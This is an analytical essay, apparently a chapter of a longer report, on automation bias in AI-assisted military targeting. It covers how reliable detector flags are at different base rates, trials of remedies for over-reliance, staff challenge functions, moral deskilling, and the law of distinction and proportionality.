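Suppose the detector flags 90 per cent of hostile vehicles and 5 per cent of harmless ones. In a district with 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile, it flags 90 hostile vehicles and 45 harmless ones, so 90 of its 135 flags (67 per cent) are right. In a second district, where only 20 of the 1,000 vehicles are hostile, it flags 18 hostile vehicles and 49 harmless ones, so only 18 of its 67 flags (27 per cent) are right. The detector's error rates are the same in both districts, but its flags are less reliable in the second because fewer of the vehicles there are hostile.

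In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are hostile, *s* the share of hostile vehicles that the detector flags, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Odds are easier to use without a calculator. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a hostile vehicle as a harmless one (90 divided by 5), so a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is hostile by 18. In the first district those odds start at 1 to 9, and a flag raises them to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. In the second they start at 1 to 49, and a flag raises them only to 18 to 49.

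This matters for confidence scores because they can depend on the mix of vehicles in the tests. If the manufacturer tested the detector on a range where half the vehicles were hostile, 95 per cent of its flags would have been right, and the manufacturer could honestly print "95%" on every box. An officer who relied on that figure in the second district would be badly misled.

| For every 1,000 vehicles | Test range, 500 hostile | First district, 100 hostile | Second district, 20 hostile |
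|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 450 | 90 | 18 |
| Harmless vehicles flagged | 25 | 45 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 67% | 27% |
| Share right if an independent detector agrees | over 99% | 97% | 87% |

All of this assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same outside the test range. Dust, new camouflage or a different camera angle could raise them without lowering the score on the screen. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same danger in hospitals, where a usually reliable system may make a confident error on an unfamiliar kind of case and a busy clinician may not question it. The officer therefore needs to know what the tests covered and at least roughly how common real targets are in the district, neither of which the box shows.

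### Two systems with one source

The last row of the table shows how much a second opinion can help. In the second district, an independent detector with the same error rates would also flag about 16 of the 18 hostile vehicles, but only two or three of the 49 harmless ones. A vehicle flagged by both detectors would very probably be hostile.

But suppose both programs use the same drone video, and a trailer under a tarpaulin that fools one also fools the other. The second program might then flag the same 67 vehicles, and the two would agree on all of them but be right about only 27 per cent. Real pairs of systems will usually fall somewhere between these extremes, and an officer who doesn't know where should not treat agreement as confirmation.

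Old records cause the same problem. Marijan writes that outdated intelligence, rather than AI, was probably responsible for the 2026 American strike on a girls' school in southern Iran that killed at least 157 people. If so, a second AI system that used the same records could have confirmed the target. People can also pass on one source as if it were several. The Vincennes team's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 came from one operator's stray reading, no matter how many of them came to share it.

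For the truck beside the farm, independent evidence might be a radio intercept, a patrol report, or last week's video of the same truck carrying hay. A second analyst's reading of the same frame would be much weaker evidence.

### Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

None of the experiments with West Point cadets, Australian trainees or Israeli personnel tested a remedy. Trials of remedies have mostly involved students, online workers and professional pilots, so the results suggest what might help officers but don't show how much it would help.

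The best numbers on deciding before seeing an AI system's suggestion come from Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 online participants to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The researchers call these three arrangements "cognitive forcing functions" because they push people to think before they accept an answer.

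When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion agreed with it 64 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time. Those in the forcing conditions agreed with it 48 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three forcing conditions did not differ significantly, so the trial does not show that deciding first works better than a compulsory pause.

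Forcing may also have made people slightly more likely to reject good advice. Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 56 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 57 per cent with forcing. Since the forcing group did much better when the AI was wrong, it must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, roughly 67 per cent of answers were correct with forcing and 72 per cent with immediate advice, a gap small enough to be due to chance. An armed force that introduces such a pause should therefore count the correct recommendations its officers reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

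Telling people to check seems to do less than explaining why they need to. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight-simulator experiment with 144 students. An automated aid gave each crew six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. The gauges and map on the same screen were always right, and the students knew it. Students told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they had to verify them followed 3.31, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. A third group also had to verify the instructions, but first learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59.

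A short briefing cut these errors by about a third compared with the first group. But even the third group followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions, and the briefing did not reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect on either kind of error. Skitka tested people in the same session as the briefing, so the experiment could not show whether the benefit would last until the next day or through a deployment.

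Practice with planted errors produced the opposite pattern. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the system missing a fault, while the others only heard that this could happen. Those who experienced the misses later made fewer omission errors but were just as likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The result is tentative because the study was small, but it suggests that practice protects people against the kind of failure they have met. If so, an exercise for targeting officers would need to include false targets, missed targets and wrong estimates of civilian harm, because practice with one kind of error might not prepare them for the others.

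Holding people accountable has produced mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat-identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. Of these studies, this one used the task closest to military work, though its participants were not soldiers. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held professional pilots accountable in a simulator, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did better, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the data. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

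How carefully people check a recommendation probably depends partly on what they are held accountable for. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, reports that earlier flight-simulator research found that accountability for overall performance or accurate decisions can reduce automation bias. Officers who are judged mainly on how many targets they process have a reason to check less.

According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the detector highlights the part of a picture it has classified as a gun barrel, the officer can look and see that it is actually an exhaust pipe. But if a system's explanation is that a man's calls and movements match those of known fighters, the officer has a reason to believe it and no quick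 way to check it. The Israeli participants were no longer reluctant to approve machine-proposed strikes once they received more detail, which would be an improvement only if the detail helped them tell good proposals from bad ones.

Language models can supply a plausible explanation for almost anything, which makes their recommendations harder to check. *Trusting the Tool* describes research in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood the material well when they had learned the least. An officer should ask the model for the original report or image and examine it.

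Two other remedies come from intelligence work. In adversarial questioning, someone asks the analyst what would have to be true for the recommendation to be wrong, and which evidence counts against it. In generating alternatives, the analyst writes down other explanations, such as that the truck belongs to a farmer or that fighters abandoned it last month. A doctoral experiment compared the two methods with 156 people on simulated cyber-intelligence tasks. Adversarial questioning did best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over a control group, and helped most when the evidence was ambiguous. That is a very large effect for a method that takes so little effort, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before armed forces rely on the result.

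### Why rare errors are harder to catch

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people detected more failures when an automated system was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people working without it. In Skitka's other simulator experiment, with 80 students, those with an aid that was right 94 per cent of the time handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it. But the aid failed to announce six of the events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

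On average, these students put the aid's reliability at about 82 per cent, well below the true figure, yet they followed nearly four of its six wrong instructions. Teaching officers to be sceptical of AI may therefore change what they say about a system more than how they check it.

Experience gives some protection against wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Accuracy among inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 per cent when the suggestion was correct to 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3 per cent to 45.5 per cent.

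*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers evidence that professionals doing their own work are much less prone to automation bias, although the radiologists' case weighs against this. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine used online workers, who have little stake in the answer and want to finish quickly. The figures from the meal experiment may therefore be too high for officers. But professionals' knowledge helps only if they use it before accepting the answer, and a run of correct suggestions makes that feel unnecessary.

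A more accurate system can be the better choice even if officers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and officers catch 60 of them, while another makes ten errors in 1,000 and officers catch two. The second system lets eight errors through instead of 40. An aid can also be too unreliable to use. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* puts the critical level at about 70 to 75 per cent reliability, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one. When a system is very accurate, armed forces should not rely on a tired officer to notice its rare errors by watching, and should have someone test samples of its output on a schedule.

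### Who objects in a staff

Most officers receive recommendations as members of a staff, but having more people check a recommendation does not necessarily catch more errors. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, half the crews had a second member who was also responsible for watching the system. They made no fewer errors of either kind than people working alone. Skitka had considered this possibility beforehand, because earlier research showed that people often put in less effort in groups. In one such study, people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A second signature on a strike request may also fail to reduce errors if each officer assumes that the other has checked it.

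A staff can also suffer from *groupthink*, in which members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. A machine's recommendation could cause this early, because the staff sees an answer before anyone has argued for another.

The usual remedy is a *challenge function*, a standing arrangement that obliges someone to question assumptions and recommendations. The Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war criticised the British government's tendency to groupthink. The Ministry of Defence responded in 2018 with a handbook, *The Good Operation*, which tells staffs that everyone can challenge in the interest of good decisions. It recommends outside opinions, wargames and red teams, which are independent groups that attack a plan to find its weaknesses. In 2022 the ministry set up an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge to do this kind of work for its senior leaders.

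Permitting officers to challenge a decision is a weaker check than requiring them to. On the Vincennes, a rule that the captain had to answer an officer's objection before firing might have led someone to read the altitude off the console. It might also have taken time that the captain believed he didn't have.

In a targeting cell, the commander could name one person on each shift to object, and rotate the job so that nobody gets a reputation for being difficult. That person would need access to sources the system doesn't use and authority to delay an approval. It would also help if they were not responsible for how many targets the cell processes. A lieutenant is unlikely to contradict a colonel unless the colonel has asked for disagreement in advance and has visibly changed a decision because of it.

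For larger plans, the red team's position matters, because a team far from the decision-makers is easy to ignore and one too close to them may start to share their assumptions. Micah Zenko, who has written about red teams, argues that leaders must be willing to hear bad news and act on it.

Challengers can also be wrong, or have motives of their own. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Pentagon office led by Douglas Feith supplied an alternative to the CIA's intelligence. Feith defended this as healthy criticism, but Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support a policy the administration already preferred. A staff could misuse a challenge function in the same way by questioning the machine's recommendations only when they are against a strike. The challenger should have to question decisions to reject a recommendation as well as decisions to approve one,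 which would also guard against algorithm aversion.

Software can help identify some objections. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, is developing software through its REASON programme to find overlooked evidence and weak reasoning in analysts' reports. This could help a tired analyst, provided the software has access to different evidence. If it uses the same outdated records as the system that proposed the target, it is no more independent than a second detector run on the same video.

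### When there is no time to check

Researchers disagree on whether time pressure makes people more prone to automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Even where time pressure does not increase the bias, it limits checking, because independent evidence takes time to find.

In the second district, the detector flagged 67 vehicles. An analyst who spent 15 minutes on each would need almost 17 hours. If the commander wanted strikes within two hours, the analyst could check only eight. The staff could leave the other 59 alone until someone had looked at them. If it approved strikes on those 59 without checking them, it should expect about 43 to be harmless, however well trained the analyst was.

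Armed forces are buying AI systems largely to go faster. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports a demonstration of Maven Smart System by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said that people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, work that Maven now handled in one. The old process was clearly wasteful, but each transfer may have given someone a reason to look at the target again. An armed force that removes these steps should decide where that second look will happen.

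Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staffs have to work through decisions. According to Marijan, about 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. That rate gives an idea of how quickly a staff might have to find new targets as the war goes on. It doesn't show how long anyone spent checking the first ones, since planners may have chosen and reviewed many of them well before the war.

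Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. This rule would do little unless the Pentagon also provided enough reviewers or accepted fewer targets. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. A recorded approval doesn't show whether the reviewer had time to look for reasons to reject the target.

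### Whether the fault lies with officers or organisations

There is a strong argument that training officers to resist automation bias is the wrong remedy. In their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts and beginners, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. They also found that complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system properly, arises when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

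Organisations control most of the conditions that make automation bias worse. They decide how many tasks an officer does at once and how long shifts last, and they buy the systems and approve the screens. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points to software that cannot express its uncertainty reliably, interfaces that make acceptance effortless, and organisations that treat AI as authoritative. All three suggest to users that checking is impossible or unnecessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats it as a bias that organisations have as well as individuals.

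Sometimes the organisation is right to tell people not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer flies the aircraft more safely. Officers learn from many such rules to trust the machine over their own judgement. A careful officer who stops to question a target then looks slow when others approve theirs in seconds. On this view, a training course makes individuals responsible for resisting pressures that their own superiors created, and gives those superiors someone to blame when it fails.

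The argument that training is not enough on its own is persuasive, but training can still make errors less common. Skitka's short briefing cut commission errors by about a third. Officers also make the organisation's choices, such as how many flags a staff can review in a night. A commander who understands why only 27 per cent of flags are right in one district is more likely to give the staff enough time to review them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want training for the commanders who rely on AI systems and the technicians who maintain them, as well as for operators.

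Institutions need this knowledge to work properly. An objector who does not know what a confidence score means will be satisfied to hear that it is high. But an officer who has learned to ask for independent evidence can do little with that skill if the answer will arrive after the strike. Marijan therefore asks for training, time, authority and institutional support together. Kahn is optimistic that armed forces can provide them, because they have more control over their users' training, procedures and testing than companies that sell software to the public do.

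The trials support this combined approach only indirectly. Skitka varied the briefing, the size of the crew and the prompt on the screen, but not the workload. A more useful experiment would train half of a group of working staffs, then give half of the trained staffs and half of the untrained ones enough time to check. If training helped only the staffs that had time, armed forces would know that a course without extra people is largely wasted. If it also helped the hurried staffs, that would be evidence against the pessimists' view.

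## Moral reasoning when a machine has proposed an answer

An officer can check a recommendation thoroughly, find it accurate, and still doubt that anyone should act on it. Suppose a brigade is advancing on a town, and a decision-support system ranks a vehicle workshop first among the day's targets because the enemy army repairs its supply trucks there. Six army mechanics sleep in the building. The brigade's lawyer has found the strike lawful because the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. But the workshop also makes parts for the town's water pumps, the enemy seems to be withdrawing, and the targeting officer does not think the brigade should bomb it.

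More evidence about the trucks would not remove this doubt, because the officer already accepts the system's assessment of them.

### Where the proposal interferes

Dobos and colleagues break moral decision-making into steps: noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it, reaching an overall judgement and acting on it. A machine's proposal can interfere with any of these steps, but it probably does the most harm to noticing, because officers cannot correct for a consideration they never noticed.

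The system's entry for the workshop gives the number of trucks repaired each week, a recommended bomb and an estimate of how many civilians the blast would kill. It has no field for water. It offers a choice of weapons and times, but not the option of waiting a week or hitting the trucks on the road. An officer who starts from this entry will mostly think about the trucks and the blast.

People also leave options off their lists, sometimes rightly. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger whose sniper team was watching the Afghan border in 2004. A girl of five or six walked towards them with some goats, acting as a spotter for Taliban fighters. Scharre believed she was technically a lawful target, yet when the team later discussed what they could have done, nobody suggested shooting her. Software that listed everyone it classified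 as a lawful target would have included her, and someone would then have had to decide to take her off the list.

A ranking also depends on weights that its designers chose. If they scored targets by their effect on enemy supplies, the workshop's first place means only that it scored highest on that measure. An officer who reads first place as "most worth striking" has accepted the designers' weights without seeing them.

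When an AI system produces a ranked list of targets, an officer who previously needed a reason to propose a strike can instead need one to leave the top target alone. The officer can approve the strike with a click, but refusing may lead to an awkward conversation with a superior. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, connect this kind of temptation with Aristotle's *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Both teach at the US Army's staff college, and they worry that commanders will settle for a quick, technically correct answer at the expense of their own judgement.

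### Duty, consequences and character

Bain (2026) argues in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks* that the moral theories officers already study remain relevant to autonomous weapons. These theories are just as useful when an officer evaluates a ranked list produced by an AI system.

In duty-based reasoning, the officer asks what they owe and to whom. They owe protection to the brigade's soldiers, who will face the shells those trucks carry, and care to the townspeople. A high score cannot settle this, because scores are based on comparing benefits, and a duty may forbid an act however large its benefits. The officer should also be able to justify killing the six mechanics by what the mechanics do, rather than by the target's place at the top of the list.

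Ringquist and Thompson mention the doctrine of double effect, which judges an act by what a person intends rather than merely foresees, as long as the means are just. The doctrine would probably allow the strike, since the brigade does not want the pumps to fail. Stricter versions also require the officer to look for a way to keep the side effect small. One way might be to hit the trucks on the road, an option the system did not propose.

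Consequence-based reasoning resembles the system's calculation, so an officer may assume that the system has already done it. Suppose the strike would save four of the brigade's soldiers, kill the six mechanics and, by stopping the pumps, cause three civilian deaths from dirty water. The system counts only the soldiers saved and the civilians killed by the blast, so its result is four lives saved and no civilian deaths. An officer who adds the deaths from dirty water finds four lives saved and three civilian lives lost, which still narrowly favours the strike.

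Bain describes utilitarianism, the best-known theory of this kind, as giving equal consideration to everyone affected. If that includes the enemy's mechanics, the strike would kill nine people to save four. If the enemy will be gone in a few days, the strike might save only one soldier, and would then kill more people than it saved even if the officer didn't count the mechanics. The officer would therefore learn more from a better estimate of when the enemy will leave than from a better estimate of the blast. All these numbers are guesses, and an officer who dislikes the strike can easily overestimate the deaths it would cause.

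In virtue-based reasoning, the officer considers what a person of good character would do. Aristotle places courage between cowardice and foolhardiness. An officer who hesitates should be honest about whether the reason is concern for the town or reluctance to have their name on the strike. Distrust of machines is not a virtue in itself, and Ringquist and Thompson point out that someone who routinely ignores tools that could improve their decisions may lack prudence. They also think that repeated deference shapes character as much as repeated independent judgement does. An officer who approves the top target every day for a year is forming a habit of deference, even if every approval was right.

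One risk of teaching all three approaches is that officers can pick whichever one supports a decision they have already made. It helps to make them write down the best argument against that decision, whichever theory it comes from.

*Virtues and Rules in War* reports that some scholars argue that when one side can kill without risk to itself, military ethics should rely much less on virtues such as courage and mercy, and more on rules. In the workshop case, though, the rules already allow the strike, so the decision still depends on the officer's judgement unless someone writes a stricter rule.

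### Moral advice from a robot

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested whether a machine's advice can change moral choices as well as factual ones. The study randomly assigned 62 US military cadets to work with either a robot assistant (41 cadets) or a human one (21 cadets). For three months, as part of a military strategy course, the assistants helped the cadets in a simulated command post with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The robot was a head with a humanlike face on a base.

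The cadets then answered a written dilemma about a war. They chose between five outcomes, from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (scored 1) to the reverse (scored 5), with three compromises in between. After their first choice, they read their assistant's advice to minimise total deaths and chose again. The assistant then advised them to minimise civilian deaths instead, and they chose a third time. Neither piece of advice contained new facts.

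In this dilemma, the outcome with the fewest deaths was one in which only civilians died. The advice to minimise total deaths therefore favoured this outcome, which one cadet said "would make me a monster".

| | Robot assistant (41 cadets) | Human assistant (21 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the first advice | 20 (49%) | 10 (48%) |
| Of those, changed it again after the second | 18 | 10 |
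| Median score before advice | 2 | 2 |
| Median score after the first advice | 3 | 3 |
| Median score after the second advice | 2 | 1 |

About half the cadets changed their answer after the first advice, nearly all of them towards accepting more civilian deaths. Most of them changed it again as soon as the advice changed.

Of the 30 who changed their answers, 14 did not return to their original answer, and the researchers conclude from this that nearly half kept a lasting change. But the published totals imply that 13 of those 14 ended up more protective of civilians than they were at the start. They had followed the latest advice beyond their original position and kept nothing of the earlier advice to minimise total deaths. The experiment also didn't test whether any change lasted until the next day.

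The researchers also conclude that the robot influenced cadets as effectively as the human did, but the groups were too small to establish that. The difference between 49 and 48 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 26 percentage points either way, so the robot could have been much more or much less persuasive than the human. The researchers planned to test whether the two were equivalent, but they give no result for that test in the text.

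Another weakness is that no group answered three times without advice. Some people change an answer simply because they are asked again, perhaps taking the repeated question as a hint that their answer was wrong. All participants also received the two pieces of advice in the same order.

The cadets' written explanations suggest that each piece of advice drew attention to one consideration at the expense of the other. The share who mentioned minimising deaths or achieving the mission fell from 49 per cent after the first advice to 22 per cent after the second, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 33 to 57 per cent. Some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet cadets advised by the robot changed their answers about as often as those advised by the human.

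The researchers recommend that advisory systems present competing values at the same time. Officers can do something similar by asking for the case against a strike before they read the full case for it.

### Whether moral judgement fades without practice

The cadets could still reason about soldiers and civilians when something prompted them to. A more serious possibility is *moral deskilling*, in which people lose their moral judgement because machines now make the decisions that gave them practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) made this argument about the military in *The Future of Military Virtue*. She borrowed the idea of deskilling from studies of work, such as those of factories where automated tools made machinists' skills less valuable.

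Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice. They become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance, until they can judge whom to tell, when and how. Soldiers learn to use force well in the same way. If machines make the decisions, soldiers lose this practice. Without the skill it builds, even an officer who wants to do right will fail.

She accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines might make fewer errors than soldiers, but thinks the loss would still matter. Military virtue helps distinguish soldiers from criminals and mercenaries, and it allows a society to welcome its soldiers home.

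Vallor argues that keeping a human supervisor does not solve the problem, because a supervisor fit to overrule a decision must have made many decisions of the same kind and had someone correct the mistakes. The first supervisors of a new system may have that experience from earlier jobs, but their successors will not. One of her examples is a West Point algorithm that ranked members of terrorist networks as targets and tended to put mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She asks what moral skills officers would still need if they relied on such software to decide whom to target and whether to kill or capture them.

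Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman make a similar argument about working life in general. They are concerned with *practical wisdom* (Aristotle's *phronesis*), which Tsai and Ku define as the capacity to make good practical judgements. Eisikovits and Feldman argue that people develop it by weighing the details of ordinary cases, such as whom to hire or how severely to punish someone. As software takes over these decisions, people lose the habit and may then judge less well in private life too. This would be a loss even if the software's decisions were fairer. Tsai and Ku find the argument convincing.

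Eisikovits and Feldman give the example of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge who gave a lenient sentence to a man who had robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. When a higher court made her impose the legal minimum, she resigned. But Forer still had her judgement and had lost only the freedom to use it. An officer whose commander expects a strike on the top target every day may be in the same position, and refresher training would not help.

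Vallor makes a philosophical argument without measurements, and she calls deskilling an empirical question that depends on how people use a technology. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, considers deskilling a tangible threat because soldiers normally acquire military virtues by repetition on the job. Ringquist and Thompson extend the argument to commanders and staffs who use decision-support systems. They discuss the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza but state that they do not address whether it deskilled the leaders involved.

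The experiments with cadets and trainees bear only indirectly on whether officers lose practice in moral judgement. People lose practice only if they hand over their judgement, and the Australian trainees apparently didn't, since the labels made no detectable difference to their decisions. But one session cannot show what they would do after a year of reliable labels. A direct test would be to give officers moral problems to solve unaided before they join a targeting cell and again a year later, and to compare their results with those of officers from a cell without the system.

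Hovd doubts that moral judgement in war depends so heavily on experience of war. Most modern soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it, so they must bring much of their moral skill with them. He discusses Hugh Thompson, whom Vallor treats as a model of military virtue. Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between fleeing villagers and advancing US troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and to his years in the scouts and the Episcopal church. Hovd adds that if war were the only way to learn such judgement, elected civilians would be unqualified to oversee an army.

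A decent upbringing is a good reason to doubt that officers would lose their moral judgement altogether, but it gives less assurance that they would notice the harm a strike could do. It can explain why an officer would care about a town's water, but not how they would find out that a truck workshop keeps the pumps going. That takes knowledge of the district and of what bombing does to a town, and this knowledge probably fades faster than concern for other people.

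Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from changes in what a military institution can do than from changes in individuals. An army that replaced the analysts who knew the district with a ranking system could lose its ability to ask about the pumps, however conscientious the remaining officers were. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, questions whether deskilling is the right concept and argues that the debate confuses the warrior with the soldier. Vallor herself accepts that machines are not the only cause. An army can also discourage moral reasoning with legalistic templates and decision trees.

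Machines might instead leave officers more time for moral questions. Vallor notes that computers have often freed workers from filing and copying to do more demanding tasks. She suggests using AI to show soldiers the morally important features of a battlefield, or to give them feedback on how well their decisions fit military standards of honour and restraint. Such a system could have shown the targeting officer that the workshop supplied the pumps. Yang argues in *Against Moral Deference* that even artificial moral agents could help people develop practical wisdom, provided the right accountability structure is in place.

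Whether officers get this time depends on their commanders. Suppose an officer works ten hours a day and spends two hours collecting information on each target and half an hour judging it, which allows four targets a day. A new system then cuts the collecting to ten minutes. The officer now has two hours and 20 minutes to judge each target if the commander still wants four a day, but only two minutes if the commander wants 50.

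Vallor doubts that simulators could provide the missing practice, because they lack the richness and moral weight of real situations. If Hovd is right that people learn much of their moral judgement outside war, there is more reason to hope they can learn some of it in an exercise.

### Lawful targets that nobody used to find

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that if an army uses the time it saves to strike more targets, it may do moral harm even when every strike is lawful. International humanitarian law does not oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the capacity to attack them all.

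A system that finds targets quickly removes part of that limit. In a hypothetical example, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would produce 18,250 targets a year, more than 180 times as many. The army could then strike places it would once have spared only because nobody had found them, and could cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

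Shereshevsky says that this argument is theoretical, not empirical. It depends partly on whether an army has enough weapons, and enough people to approve strikes, to use the extra targets. An army that could carry out only ten strikes a day would have to pass over 40 of the system's 50 targets, but it would still strike about 36 times as many as the old process found. Shereshevsky also leaves open whether a state fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such systems.

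The old limit was arbitrary, because it spared whatever the analysts missed, whether that was a rocket launcher or a workshop. But it restrained armies whose leaders did not want to hold back. Once it is gone, lawful targets will be spared only if someone decides to spare them.

Shereshevsky and Shany consider tightening the law as one remedy. The law could presume that strikes proposed by decision-support systems are illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or permit them only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that high-value targets would be hard to define, and that the defending side might respond by moving more of its forces in among civilians.

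*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) also makes a moral argument against autonomous weapons that applies even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. Scharre's story helps explain why someone might accept that argument. If he was right about the law, a weapon that followed the rules perfectly could still have shot the girl with the goats.

Officers must therefore learn to make and defend the decision to leave a lawful target alone. A student who asks only whether a strike is lawful will approve the attack on the workshop. Students should also ask what the strike is meant to achieve, and whether the brigade would have looked for this target if the system had not found it. Some exercises should have a lawful target that is best left alone, and others should have one where holding back gets the brigade's own soldiers killed, so that students don't learn that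 refusing is the answer the instructor wants.

Officers also need to learn to tell the commander when they think a lawful target should be spared. A captain who quietly skips targets makes a decision that belongs to the commander, who may know why the strike matters. The officer in the workshop case should report that the target is lawful and the system's information accurate, then recommend against the strike because of the pumps and the withdrawal. The commander might still order the strike if the withdrawal looks like a trick. The commander can make such advice easier to give by deciding, before the day's list arrives, which kinds of lawful target the brigade will leave alone for now.

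## Legal judgement about targets proposed by a machine

The brigade's lawyer had to find the strike lawful before the targeting officer could ask whether to spare the workshop. For the strike to be lawful, the workshop had to be a military objective, the expected harm to civilians could not be excessive, and the brigade had to do what it could to verify the target and limit the harm. Lawyers call these requirements distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets them out mainly in Articles 48, 51 and 57.

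The treaty's drafters used general terms that apply to any weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, call this flexibility a strength. They think Article 57 is difficult to apply mostly because of words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which were hard to interpret long before AI. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI still changes the law in practice, because it leads people to apply the vaguer terms more mechanically. An officer who has to decide what "excessive" means may welcome a number from the system.

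### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including the United Kingdom, Australia, France, Germany and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. The treaty therefore bound none of the main parties to the war that began in Iran in February 2026.

Customary law bound the United States and Israel. It consists of rules that states generally follow and regard as legal obligations, and it applies even to states that have not joined the Protocol. Both states accept distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as customary duties, though they dispute some of the Protocol's details. Human Rights Watch relies on customary law when it applies the duty to verify targets to the Iran conflict.

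Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether a school, a house or a place of worship is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. This disputed rule matters a great deal for machine-proposed targets. The Pentagon used to deny, in its Law of War Manual, that customary law contained any such presumption. In 2023 it revised the manual to tell planners to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise.

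### Distinction

Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

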